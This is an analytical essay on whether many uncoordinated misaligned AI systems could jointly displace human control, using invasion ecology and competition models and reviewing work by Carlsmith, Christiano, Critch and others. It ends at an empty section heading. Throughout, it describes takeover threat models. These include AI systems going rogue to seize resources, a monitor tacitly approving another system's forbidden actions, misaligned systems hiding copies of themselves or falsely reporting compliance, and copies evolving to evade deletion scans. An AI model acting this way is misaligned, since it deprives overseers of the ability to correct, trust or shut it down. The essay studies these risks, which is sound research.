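# Can many uncoordinated misaligned AI systems jointly displace human control?

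## The question and the ecological ideas used to answer it

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use the term "loss of control" for a situation in which AI systems operate outside human direction and people have no clear way to regain control. A thousand AI systems might cause this by carrying out one plan, in which some disable the monitoring, some move money, and others obstruct the people who try to respond. Alternatively, each system might take a little money, computing power or authority for its own ends, without a shared plan or any interest in who governs.

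Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that risk scenarios usually involve a sudden jump in capability or a coordinated betrayal. The philosopher Adam Bales writes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) that capable and numerous AI systems might be able to seize further power, "at least if they could coordinate". In the footnotes, though, Bales allows that enough systems, each acquiring a small amount of resources, might together deprive people of what they need, as locusts strip an area of its vegetation. Bales leaves that possibility aside because modelling it would take a separate paper.

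Ecologists have studied a similar question for decades. Invasion ecology is the study of how introduced species establish, spread and sometimes displace resident species. *The impacts of biological invasions* (Haubrock, Everts and colleagues, 2026) dates the discipline from a 1958 book by the British ecologist Charles Elton. If an introduced weed can displace a meadow's resident plants without planning to, then displacement in general does not require coordination. Whether people are in a similar position to those plants is a separate question.

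The answer is yes if people could permanently lose control to many misaligned AI systems without any two of them ever acting on a shared plan or agreement. The answer is no if every credible route to a permanent loss includes a step that only cooperating systems could take, such as a monitoring system deliberately ignoring another system's theft, or if people could always undo the damage done by uncoordinated systems, however great. The question does not cover a single system powerful enough to displace people by itself, which would need neither numbers nor coordination. It also does not cover a group of people using obedient AI systems to seize power, because everyone else would then lose control to that group.

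### What it would mean to lose control

Human control is people's continuing ability to set, contest and reverse the decisions that shape their society. A city that lets software time its traffic lights has delegated a decision, but it keeps control as long as its engineers can see what the software does and replace it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not disempower people who retain effective decision rights, options for replacement and institutions able to revise the arrangement. They define permanent disempowerment as humanity's loss of both meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and the realistic mechanisms for restoring that influence.

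Bales separates three senses of disempowerment. Domination is illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who sets the training schedule with the team's consent has power over the players but does not dominate them. Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a desirable daily life, with food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilization. It is the closest of the three to the loss of human control, and it could happen to people who live comfortably. In one of Bales's scenarios, humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and a flourishing society, while AI systems build a civilization across the rest of the Milky Way. Bales considers humanity largely disenfranchised in this scenario but leaves somewhat open whether "disempowerment" is the right word. The scenario is not a loss of control under the definition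 of human control above, because those people still run their own society.

Extinction is a separate outcome from disenfranchisement, though Bales links the two in both directions. Disenfranchisement would remove a safeguard against extinction, since many decisions are now made by people who care whether humanity continues, and extinction would end all human influence. But extinction is harder to argue for than a permanent loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that human populations live far apart and in differing circumstances, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and simple survival would all fail. To show that a loss of control would be permanent, one has to explain why people could not take the decisions back.

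Definitions of loss of control disagree about whether the loss must be permanent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the definitions and found no consensus. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that a loss is irreversible, whereas the International AI Safety Report describes one with no clear path back. Stix and colleagues propose sorting events by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Their most extreme category covers maximally severe and permanent events such as human extinction, but they exclude human disempowerment because its nature is uncertain. Their scheme therefore has no obvious place for a prosperous population with no say in its own future. That is the outcome at issue with uncoordinated AI systems, and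 persistence matters more to it than severity. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), control could also be lost gradually, as AI systems accrue economic, cultural and governmental influence.

Displacement is the loss of an incumbent's position to competitors, even if the incumbent survives in a reduced role. The incumbent is the resident species in ecology or, with AI, the people and human-run institutions that now hold a role. Haubrock and colleagues describe how native animal species often shift to poorer food or more exposed nesting sites when a newcomer arrives, and then take in less energy or lose more of their young; only in extreme cases does a species disappear from a region. Kulveit and colleagues similarly distinguish two outcomes for people in an economy that AI dominates: relative disempowerment, in which people keep considerable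 wealth while their share of economic influence shrinks, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Both are displacement, but neither is a permanent loss of control until people also lose the means of reversing it.

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that the people responsible for it did not intend and would not endorse. These goals can be minor. For example, a purchasing agent that opens a second cloud account against its instructions, to finish its work faster, is misaligned even though it is not trying to take control. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" more broadly, for the degree to which any system, including an economy or a state, satisfies what people want. In their scenario, humans are displaced without coordinated power-seeking, but this does not require any AI system to depart from its designers' intentions. Only some versions of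 the scenario are therefore cases of displacement by AI that is misaligned in the first sense.

### Four grades of coordination

Coordination means acting on a shared plan or agreement, which the parties reach by communicating or through each party's expectations of the others. Someone who sees a thousand systems do the same thing in the same week may suspect a conspiracy where none exists. Four cases need separating, and AI agents that open unauthorized cloud accounts can illustrate each of them:

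- Independent action: a logistics company's agent opens an account to finish a job, and months later a bank's agent, from another developer, opens one for a reason of its own.
- Correlated behaviour: a thousand copies of one model open accounts in the same week because the same flaw in training taught them all to, and none takes the others into account.
- Tacit coordination: a monitoring system approves an account that it can recognize as forbidden, because it predicts that the account's owner will do the same for it; the two exchange no message.
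- Explicit coordination: several agents settle over a message channel who opens the accounts, who pays for them and who deletes the logs.

Independent action and correlated behaviour both count as uncoordinated. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's typology of such cases, in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, likewise counts anticipation without communication as coordination. Systems can interact without coordinating. For example, two trading agents that bid against each other for electricity affect each other's bids, and may raise household bills, without either acting on an agreement.

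Each kind of conduct requires a different response. Cutting the message channel breaks up explicit coordination, at least until the agents find another channel. Tacit coordination continues without the channel and fails only when a system can no longer predict the others or gains nothing from their help. Correlated behaviour continues even then, because it comes from a common cause. To stop it, developers can retrain the model, or customers can buy from several developers whose systems do not share the flaw. No single measure stops independent actors, so people have to find and stop them one at a time.

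All of this depends on how one counts AI systems. If a thousand copies of a model were a single AI, their correlated behaviour would be one system's act, and the question about many systems would not arise. Carlsmith suggests counting every copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training sets, as a different AI, but suspects that this rule too will have some counterintuitive results. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, define an AI population as a set of active AI systems and count its members by what they can do. They treat a controller and its internal subagents as one unit when these act as one system. Copying weights or acquiring computing power adds to the population only if it produces another active system that can help to add more. Under either rule, a thousand copies running separately are a thousand systems.

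### The stages of an invasion

Most species never become invaders, and those that do have passed a series of obstacles. *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, 2011) merged two older schemes. One, common among zoologists, followed the status a species reaches, and the other, common among botanists, listed the barriers in its way. The merged framework has four stages: transport, introduction, establishment and spread. The six barriers along these stages are geography, captivity or cultivation, survival, reproduction, dispersal and the environment of each new place. The glossary entry *invasion stages* from IPBES, the intergovernmental science-policy platform on biodiversity, lists the same stages and barriers.

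The list for AI systems is slightly different and has four stages: introduction, establishment, spread and impact. Transport can be treated as part of introduction because software crosses an ocean in seconds. Impact must be included because displacement is a kind of impact. Blackburn and colleagues deliberately leave it out of their framework because a species can do harm without ever establishing.

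Introduction is the arrival of individuals in a place where their kind did not live before. A barrier such as a fence can prevent it, and many species live for generations in cages and gardens outside their native range without escaping. A sandbox, the closed environment where developers test AI agents, is such a barrier.

A population is established once it sustains itself without further introductions. Individuals may survive and even breed while the population still dies out, because its long-term growth rate is negative. In Crawley and Tanaka's account, adding one AI agent likewise does not create a self-sustaining population, because additions have to outpace losses. Blackburn and colleagues cite starlings in New York and pines in the South African fynbos, a shrubland, as cases where a later introduction succeeded after an earlier one failed.

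As a population spreads, it reaches places less and less like the one where it first arrived, so it must repeatedly establish itself under new conditions. Even widespread species can later collapse, a pattern ecologists call boom and bust.

Haubrock and colleagues describe a broad usage in which impact means any measurable change, good or bad, that an introduced species causes in nature, the economy or society. Impact is listed as the last stage but can occur at any stage. Blackburn and colleagues give the example of a single fox that got onto Garden Island, off Western Australia, and had an impact without an established population. Some species spread widely and appear to do no harm, although Blackburn and colleagues warn that in most such cases nobody may have looked hard enough. Displacing an incumbent is a much stronger result than having an impact, and evidence of impact does not establish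 displacement.

The framework also calls for comparing species that pass a barrier with species that fail at the same barrier, to learn why some succeed. A list of famous invaders reveals little about the odds of invasion. Similarly, an AI agent that escapes a sandbox has passed one barrier, but its escape does not show whether a population of such agents could sustain itself, let alone displace humans.

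### From species to AI systems

The theory of competition is the part of invasion ecology that bears most directly on many AI systems each taking a small amount of resources. Haubrock and colleagues distinguish interference competition, in which a newcomer directly affects another species' access to a resource, from exploitative competition, in which species harm each other indirectly by depleting a resource they both need. A plan to shut people out of their own institutions would resemble interference competition, while AI systems that each take some money or computing power would resemble exploitative competition, which can occur without the competitors ever meeting.

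To use such ideas at all, one has to decide what each ecological term would stand for.

| Ecological term | Among species | Among AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | One plant or animal | One active AI system, with its model, tools and budget |
| Introduction | Release or escape into a new place | Deployment by people, escape from a test environment, or start-up by another AI system |
| Resource | Food, light, space, nesting sites | Money, computing power, energy, authority to decide |
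| Niche | The resources and conditions on which a species depends | The role a system fills, such as trading, hiring or screening loans |
| Incumbent | The resident species | The people and human-run institutions that now hold the role |
| Removal | Killing or capture | Shutdown, withdrawal of credentials, deletion of weights |

Every row is a hypothesis to be tested, and some look weaker than others. Exploitative competition requires a resource that becomes scarcer for others when one party uses it. Bales notes that the means of power do not always work this way, since a new mining technology may increase the stock of minerals for everybody, while theft or a run on a limited stock leaves others with less. Authority seems to fit the ecological pattern better than wealth does, because an economy can grow, but a loan officer no longer makes the final decision on a loan if an AI system makes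 it.

The concept of introduction is a doubtful match for a different reason. Ecologists call an introduced population established if it can persist once people stop bringing in new individuals. Companies deploy AI systems on purpose and pay to keep them running, so an AI population could become very large and displace people from many roles without being established in this sense. It might also shrink quickly if the companies stopped paying.

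Eradication means removing every individual from a defined area with no expected return. Crawley and Tanaka count only active systems, so shutting down every unit would reduce an AI population to zero. This would not eradicate the population if its weights were still stored on a disk and could be run again.

The row for the incumbent may be the weakest. Unlike resident plants, people can outlaw a newcomer or switch it off, as long as they hold the offices that issue such orders.

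## Arguments about losing control without coordination

Anyone who argues that uncoordinated AI systems could displace human control has to explain how people would lose the positions from which they can order a shutdown, or why such orders would fail. Some writers argue that many AI systems would each seize power for themselves. Others think that institutions would stop needing people, or that natural selection would favour the systems hardest to switch off.

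### Many systems going rogue separately

Carlsmith calls an AI system rogue if it tries to gain or keep power in harmful ways that nobody intended. Humanity is in what Carlsmith calls a "global vulnerability condition" when it stays in control only because AI systems choose not to go rogue, because people successfully restrict what the systems can do, or because of some mix of the two. A company is in the same position on a small scale if it knows its model could break out of its servers and relies on the model choosing not to.

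Carlsmith sorts these conditions by how many AI systems would have to go rogue and whether they would have to work together. One system might be enough if it had a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead so large that it could take over the world unaided. Several systems might succeed only by cooperating, or they might go rogue separately. In Carlsmith's example of the separate case, company A's best model goes rogue and people ask company B's best model to help stop it. Company B's model then goes rogue too, for its own reasons, and neither model helps the other or expects help.

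The most dangerous version of the separate case can be set out as an argument:

1. Many AI systems can each go rogue alone, by many methods and with a high chance of success.
2. Each of them would rather have the extra power than carry on with its assigned work.
3. They act close enough together in time that people cannot stop one before the next begins.
4. Together they take more than people can lose while staying in control.
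5. Therefore people lose control, although no AI system has helped another.

Carlsmith describes this as a condition people could find themselves in, but does not predict it. Carlsmith makes the broader prediction that the default path leads to some kind of global vulnerability condition, in which single systems, cooperating systems and separate systems might all contribute to the loss of control.

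The high chance of success matters because, in Carlsmith's analysis, a system deciding whether to go rogue would weigh how content it is with its best alternative, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes the steps needed to get it, and how bad failure would be. Carlsmith compares it to an employee who could hack the company's payment system and steal $10 million, with even odds of success and a life on the run afterwards. Many people who would like $10 million would turn that down. If success were nearly certain, fear of failure would no longer deter the system, and with many methods to choose from, it could probably find one that its scruples allowed. It would then go rogue if it valued the power even slightly more than its best alternative. If taking power were harder, the argument would need another reason why many systems, with different goals and scruples, would all take the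 risk.

Carlsmith points out that the timing also needs explaining. If systems go rogue years apart, people have time to catch one and correct the fault before the next. Correlated misalignment could make them go rogue closer together. Copies of one model share nearly all their faults, and Carlsmith thinks it plausible that some correlation persists across generations of models and across companies that train them in similar ways. A flaw in a popular training method could therefore make many companies' systems misaligned in the same way in the same year, without any contact among the systems. However, developers could also find a shared flaw once and fix it everywhere.

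The least supported premise is that the systems' separate gains add up to a loss of human control. Carlsmith assumes this to describe the case. A thousand systems that each steal some computing power might leave people poorer and angrier but still in charge of the courts, the power stations and the data centres.

### Would rival AI systems protect people?

If the systems want different things, each has reason to stop the others from taking control. Any computing power that one system takes is unavailable to the rest, so a system might report its rivals or help people stop them. A system that expects stronger competitors next year may also try to take control now, while its chances are poor, and a series of failed attempts would warn people well before one succeeded. On this view, the lack of coordination reduces the danger, and a balance of power among many AI systems is safer than a single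 dominant system.

Carlsmith accepts part of this. Carlsmith's hope of avoiding a single dominant AI depends on other powerful AI systems to restrain it. But people who rely on those systems are exposed if each one also stops working for the people who instruct it and pursues its own goals. Rivals restrain one another for their own benefit. Two armies fighting over a valley may keep each other from holding it, but neither gives it back to the farmers. Whether the farmers end up with more or less depends on how much the armies hurt each other compared with how much they hurt the farmers. Mathematical models of competition make this comparison precise.

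A balance of power looks more promising if some of the AI systems that check the others are unlikely to go rogue. Carlsmith suggests using systems that do not plan as agents, or that care only about the task in front of them. Looking for backdoors in code, for instance, does not seem to require long-term aims. One company's model may also stay faithful when another's does not, because the two were trained differently. A balance of power protects people if misalignment is only weakly correlated across systems and enough capable systems remain on people's side. If every powerful system is misaligned, rivalry may prevent any one of them from winning, but it does not return control to people.

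### Two earlier stories

Older accounts of failure with many AI systems put less weight on a decision to seize power. In the first part of the scenario in *What failure looks like*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), AI makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure than goals that they care about but cannot measure. For example, a police force can use trial and error to reduce reported crimes more easily than it can prevent crime. Eventually the number falls because the system suppresses complaints and hides failures. At first people notice such problems and choose better measures, but as society grows more complicated, the repairs themselves require AI systems that pursue measurable goals. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

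In the second part, some AI systems come to seek influence. Training does not remove them, because performing well in training helps them gain influence. They make themselves useful until society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed at once. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes a few to fail, and the disturbance spreads to others. This requires no agreement among the systems, just as a bank run requires no common plan among depositors, who each withdraw money because others are likely to. The AI case is still close to tacit coordination, and it would count as tacit coordination if the systems waited to act until they could count on one another's help.

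A commenter on Christiano's post objected that such stories hide the use of force. The commenter argued that if AI systems take resources from people who object, the armies that matter must by then be automated, and people must be unable to defeat them. Christiano imagines military leaders whose order is ignored. A thousand automated units could each ignore an order for their own reasons, without coordinating, but they would probably have to coordinate to defeat people who fight back.

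Taking control back could become difficult even without a fight. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared AI systems to employees and suggested that it would be too late to reverse course once people had delegated their work to 100 billion of them. By then, almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AI systems, would oppose the change.

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, argued that humans could lose control through competition among systems. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that continues in much the same way whichever agents perform its parts, as wars and economies do. In one of Critch's stories, companies hand their management over to AI, and the most automated ones negotiate and deliver fastest. They come to trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing,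 until this "production web" needs nothing from businesses outside it. It gradually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people depend on. The argument assumes that companies that consult people less can act faster, that faster companies take business from slower ones, and that no company can slow down alone without losing business. It follows that the economy comes to serve production for its own sake, whatever the owners of each company wanted.

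Readers asked why this would happen if each company's AI were faithful to its shareholders, since a faithful automated chief executive would warn the board of the danger. When food and air ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. Critch answered that the boards would already have told their AI systems to stop consulting the boards, because rival companies had done so. Every board would prefer that all of them slowed down, but they would fail to agree to do so. This answer makes Critch's story one in which people lose control because companies and their AI systems coordinate too little.

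### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument about competition from companies to culture and the state. Their case for gradual disempowerment runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human labour and thought.
2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for most of that labour and thought.
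3. Competition will push companies and governments to adopt it, including those that would rather wait.
4. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve people, and people have less power to steer them.
5. Influence lost in one institution weakens people's hold on the others.
6. Therefore people could permanently lose influence over all of them, although no AI system has sought power.

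In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% goes to pay for labour. Kulveit and colleagues infer that the economy consists mostly of people producing things for other people. Customers can buy coffee mainly because they earn money by working. If AI does the work, money stops flowing to workers by default, and companies have less reason to produce what those workers would have bought. Strikes also lose their force, because companies no longer depend on the workers' labour.

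Governments need citizens to pay taxes and staff the state. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the population it recruits them from risks a coup. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which can depend less on their citizens because they live on oil revenue or similar income. Taxes on AI profits could have the same effect, and automated police and soldiers would replace the people who might refuse orders. Cultural movements that ruin their followers have tended to disappear along with them, but this would no longer hold if AI systems could keep a movement going without followers.

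An attempted remedy in one area can reduce people's influence in another. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to everyone who has lost a job, people depend on the government for their living, while the government no longer depends on them for revenue. The loss of control also gets harder to reverse over time, because people and companies stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over.

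The argument depends most on the premise that institutions serve people because they depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to judge, since nobody has seen a society that runs without human labour. Rentier states are only a partial test because they still employ human soldiers and officials. Their record is also mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Established institutions may outlast the dependence that helped create them, though nobody knows for how long.

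### Would people, laws and states respond?

In his critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička concedes that the gradual accounts are right to look beyond technology but argues that they leave out how societies respond to it. In these accounts, feedback only makes matters worse and people are onlookers, although disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organized resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička adds that the workers AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize. Creative workers have already used strikes and collective bargaining to demand rules on AI.

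Jedlička also doubts that the loss would be uniform. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger worker protections than the United States, and the Chinese state tightly controls how companies deploy AI. Jedlička therefore expects regions to take different paths, with reversals and sudden breaks, whereas Kulveit and colleagues predict global and permanent disempowerment.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and organize to stop the process. They reply that companies will use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, and that states which hold back will lose ground to states that don't. Some of Jedlička's own material supports this reply. The machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and one mechanism Jedlička wants to add is lock-in, which makes early choices hard to reverse. Jedlička makes a good case that people would fight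 over their displacement, but gives much less reason to think they would win.

Differences between regions are a more serious problem for the gradual argument. If Europe kept people in most of the roles that matter and its economy survived, humanity would have somewhere to recover from. Concluding that the loss would be permanent therefore requires assuming that regions which hold back would be too poor or too weak to stay independent. That depends on how large an advantage full automation gives, which Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate.

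Any response to gradual loss of control would also have to work differently from a shutdown order. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes this kind of loss as unintentional and caused by many agents. Much of the risk management would therefore have to come late in the process, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people can still meet their needs. Laws that do this would restrict companies and voters who benefit from AI, so they would probably be harder to enact than an order to switch off a dangerous machine.

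Other critics could accept that institutions will need fewer people and still expect a few people to hold control. A ruler with obedient automated police needs neither public support nor willing soldiers, so control might pass to that ruler, or to the owners of AI companies, long before humans lost it altogether. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI systems will work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to oversee closely, so a great deal of power may in effect pass to the systems. A ruler who insisted on reviewing every decision would also be at a disadvantage against one who did not. Neither point shows that these rulers or owners would lose control, since a dictator can delegate most decisions and keep the power to reverse them.

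Uncoordinated displacement could also end in an ordinary AI takeover. Once AI systems ran most of the economy and the army, a single system or a cooperating group could seize the rest. The earlier displacement would have made this easier by removing the people who could have resisted, but the takeover would have caused the permanent loss of control.

### Selection for systems that escape control

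Two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, a paper of April 2026, consider AI systems that can evolve by natural selection. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems get copied, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which systems spread in open environments and human control over copying erodes. Their argument can be reduced to these steps:

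1. If AI systems make copies that inherit their differences, and some kinds leave more copies than others, the population evolves.
2. Where people do not control the copying, the kinds that copy themselves most successfully become common, whether or not they are useful to anyone.
3. Attempts to remove them that fall short of complete success leave behind the ones best at avoiding removal.
4. The systems use resources that people also need.
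5. Therefore a population of AI systems could become steadily harder to remove while taking more from people, without any plan or agreement.

Suppose a security scan deletes nine in ten unauthorized copies of an AI agent. The survivors will tend to be the copies the scan is worst at finding, and their copies will inherit whatever hid them. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in the same way. Such evolution does not require high intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which has evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects. Müller and colleagues conclude that people must keep complete, centralized control over the copying of AI systems.

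The philosophers Boudry and Friederich had already argued in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that AI development is closer to domestication than to natural selection. Developers choose which models to keep and can choose docile ones, much as farmers chose docile animals. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems that "went feral", reproducing without human supervision, could be a grave danger. They disagree with Müller and colleagues mostly about whether current AI development is moving in that direction.

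Müller and colleagues reply that farmers selected for traits such as the taste of milk, which had no effect on their control over the animals. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive them. Also, anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are published, so no single breeder is in charge. Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that dogs also had thousands of independent breeders, who bred them in many directions, and that chess programs have far surpassed human grandmasters without becoming harder to control. The point about dogs is fair, but chess is a weak comparison because a chess program can act only on the board.

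The two sides continued the exchange in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that breeding could fail even under human control, because developers judge complex systems by their behaviour and cannot test for every rare, catastrophic failure. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting security flaws. They say this copying makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible, but acknowledge that it is not yet a result of evolution. Self-copying alone is also far from an established population.

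Boudry thinks that some AI systems will probably go feral one day and that people would find it very hard to remove them all. Boudry thinks the likely result is an arms race like the one between malware and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. Docile AI systems would help people hunt the feral ones. This is a good reason to doubt that selection alone would end human control, provided that the docile systems stay docile and people can still afford to run them. Selection also does not guarantee that an efficiently self-copying system will sooner or later divert resources vital to human survival, although the HUN-REN centre's account of the paper warns that it will. Most introduced species never become invaders, even though many of them could use land and water that people also need.

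*Instrumental succession* raises the more general concern that much speculation about AI wrongly assumes engineered systems will behave like evolved organisms. This concern applies to any argument that assumes today's models have an animal's drive to survive. It has less force here, because Müller and colleagues derive selfish behaviour from uncontrolled copying rather than assuming it.

### Would capable AI systems start to coordinate?

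AI systems able to run companies and armies might also be very good at reaching agreements. A commenter on Christiano's post suggested that they could merge their goals or become clones of one another, and so avoid the difficulties people have in cooperating. The uncoordinated case might then be a brief stage before a coordinated takeover. Christiano replied that easier coordination would make the risks in the story worse without changing its outline.

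Carlsmith gives two reasons why AI systems might coordinate: they might share the same long-term goals, or they might make a deal that serves their different goals. But copies of the same model could each want power for themselves, like clones of a selfish person. A deal among systems with different values leaves each with a smaller share, and some systems might get a better deal from people. Developers can also monitor messages between systems and give the systems conflicting incentives.

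If people lost the means to reverse their displacement before AI systems made their first agreement, coordination would not have been necessary for that loss, even if the systems cooperated later. If the agreements came first, events would not show whether uncoordinated systems could have caused the same loss.

Easy coordination among AI systems would also help people whose systems were obedient. In Critch's production web, every board wants all the companies to slow down, but none can arrange it. Obedient AI systems that negotiated well could propose an agreement to slow down, check that the other companies kept to it, and penalize those that did not. If AI systems will cooperate easily, there is therefore more reason to worry about a takeover by misaligned systems and less reason to worry about a race among obedient ones.

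### Obedient systems, misaligned systems and the facts in dispute

The argument about many systems going rogue separately and the second half of Christiano's story, in which AI systems seek influence, both require misaligned goals. The gradual disempowerment argument applies even if the systems are obedient. Critch's production web also requires little or no misalignment in any one system, though critics of the story dispute this. The police system in the first half of Christiano's story is an intermediate case because it pursues exactly the number it was told to pursue, but by means its owners would not endorse. Selection can begin with obedient systems and produce misaligned ones.

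The arguments are stronger in combination. Competition explains how AI systems could come to hold so many roles without seizing any of them, which the argument about rogue systems does not. People might then be unable to take those roles back because the systems are misaligned. An obedient system that has replaced a thousand tax officials will stop work when a new law requires it to, but a misaligned one may hide copies of itself or falsely report that it has complied. If thousands of systems did this separately, each to pursue its own task, people could lose the power to reverse their displacement without facing any organized opponent.

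Whether this could happen depends on matters of fact on which the two sides make different assumptions:

- How strongly misalignment is correlated across developers. With strong correlation, many systems could fail in the same period and few would be left to help. With weak correlation, people could use faithful systems against the others and deal with failures one at a time.
- Whether separate gains add up. Rivals may do more harm to one another than to people, and they may take resources that people can replace. The argument for a loss of control needs them to deplete something that people cannot do without, such as the authority to make and enforce decisions.
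- How far institutions serve people because they need human labour, and how long laws and customs survive once that need has gone.
- How large an advantage a fully automated company or country has over one that keeps people in charge. If the advantage is small, some regions can hold back and remain independent.
- Whether AI systems can sustain a population without people's help. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators have no agreed measure of when a deployed system has become evolvable enough to need controls on its copying.
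- Whether people remove unwanted systems faster than the survivors multiply and learn to avoid removal.
- Whether AI systems that are able to coordinate do so, how early they start, and whether they side with one another or with people.

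## Models of competition: when several weak competitors exclude an incumbent

How much many AI systems take from one another partly determines whether their separate gains add up to a loss of human control. Ecologists study problems of this kind with a standard set of equations for populations that draw on shared resources. The equations contain no term for plans, messages or agreements.

### Two species

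The Lotka–Volterra competition equations carry the names of Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who both studied competition between species in the early twentieth century. *Modeling Income Distribution with the Gause-Witt Population Ecology System* (2025) names them after two other researchers, partly because Georgy Gause gave them clear experimental support, and applies them to competition over income. For two species they are:

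dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂)

N₁ is the size of species 1's population, and dN₁/dt is how fast that size changes. The growth rate r₁ is how fast the population grows, per individual, when it is small and has no competitors. The carrying capacity K₁ is the number of individuals the habitat can support when species 1 lives there alone. The competition coefficient α₁₂ converts members of species 2 into an equivalent number of members of species 1. If species 1 is sheep, species 2 is rabbits and α₁₂ is 0.1, ten rabbits deprive the sheep of as much grass as one more sheep would. The large bracket is the fraction of the pasture's capacity for sheep that is still free. The flock grows when the bracket is positive, stays the same size when it is zero and shrinks when it is negative.

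To find out which species wins, ecologists ask whether a few individuals of one could increase in a place that the other already fills. Suppose species 2 is at its capacity K₂ and a handful of species 1 arrive. Their bracket is 1 − α₁₂K₂/K₁, so they increase if α₁₂K₂ is less than K₁. When both capacities equal 1, this means that a newcomer gets in if the resident's effect on it is below 1, or in other words if the residents hold one another back more than they hold back the newcomer. Applying the test in both directions gives four outcomes:

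| Effect of species 2 on species 1 | Effect of species 1 on species 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Below 1 | Each can invade the other, so they coexist |
| Below 1 | Above 1 | Species 1 excludes species 2 |
| Above 1 | Below 1 | Species 2 excludes species 1 |
| Above 1 | Above 1 | Neither can invade, so whichever settles first wins |

The last outcome is a priority effect, or first-arrival advantage. Stroud, Delory and colleagues (2024), in *Priority effects transcend scales and disciplines in biology*, use the term whenever the order in which species arrive changes how they affect one another. Grainger, Letten and colleagues (2019), in *Applying modern coexistence theory to priority effects*, tested for it in four strains of yeast that live in flower nectar. They let one strain settle in artificial nectar, added a second, and then repeated the test with the roles reversed. In 13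 of the 32 combinations of strains and nectars, neither strain could invade the other, and in the remaining 19 the same strain won whether it arrived first or second, although fewer than half of these results were statistically clear. A weaker strain never invaded a stronger one, but it could sometimes keep the stronger one out by arriving first. This happened more often in sugary nectar, where the strains were more evenly matched.

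An incumbent can therefore hold its place against a better competitor if the gap in ability is small and each side harms the other more than it harms itself.

### Niche overlap and competitive ability

A competition coefficient mixes two things: how far the species want the same resources, and how good each is at living on them. The ecologist Peter Chesson, in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*, separates them. Niche overlap, written ρ (rho), runs from 0 for species that share no resources to 1 for species that use exactly the same ones in the same proportions. Competitive ability, written κ (kappa), is the most that a species can harvest, minus the intake it needs just to maintain its numbers, divided by how sensitive its growth is to changes in supply. Two species coexist if

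ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ.

If two species overlap completely (ρ = 1), the slightest advantage lets one exclude the other. To exclude the other at an overlap of 2/3, the better competitor has to be more than 1.5 times as able, and at an overlap of 0.1, more than ten times as able. Chesson explains that a fitter species harms another only to the extent that the two use the same resources.

The maintenance requirement matters for any incumbent that needs resources to keep going. A species can disappear while some of its food remains, because too little is left to sustain it. Similarly, a newspaper can close while it still has readers, because they no longer bring in enough money to cover its costs. Chesson adds that a predator which kills the dominant species raises that species' maintenance requirement and so lowers its κ, which can allow a weaker competitor to survive beside it. Shutting down some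 of the AI systems that compete with people might help people in the same way.

*Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* (2022) warns that this way of dividing up competition works only in models that resemble Lotka and Volterra's, and that calling κ₁/κ₂ a "fitness ratio" can mislead. For a single pair with constant coefficients, the inequality is just a rearrangement of the invasion test. When both capacities are 1, ρ is the square root of α₁₂ × α₂₁, so two species with an effect of 0.5 on each other have an overlap of 0.5. If they are also equally able, they coexist, because either would need twice the other's ability to exclude it.

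### A species between two neighbours

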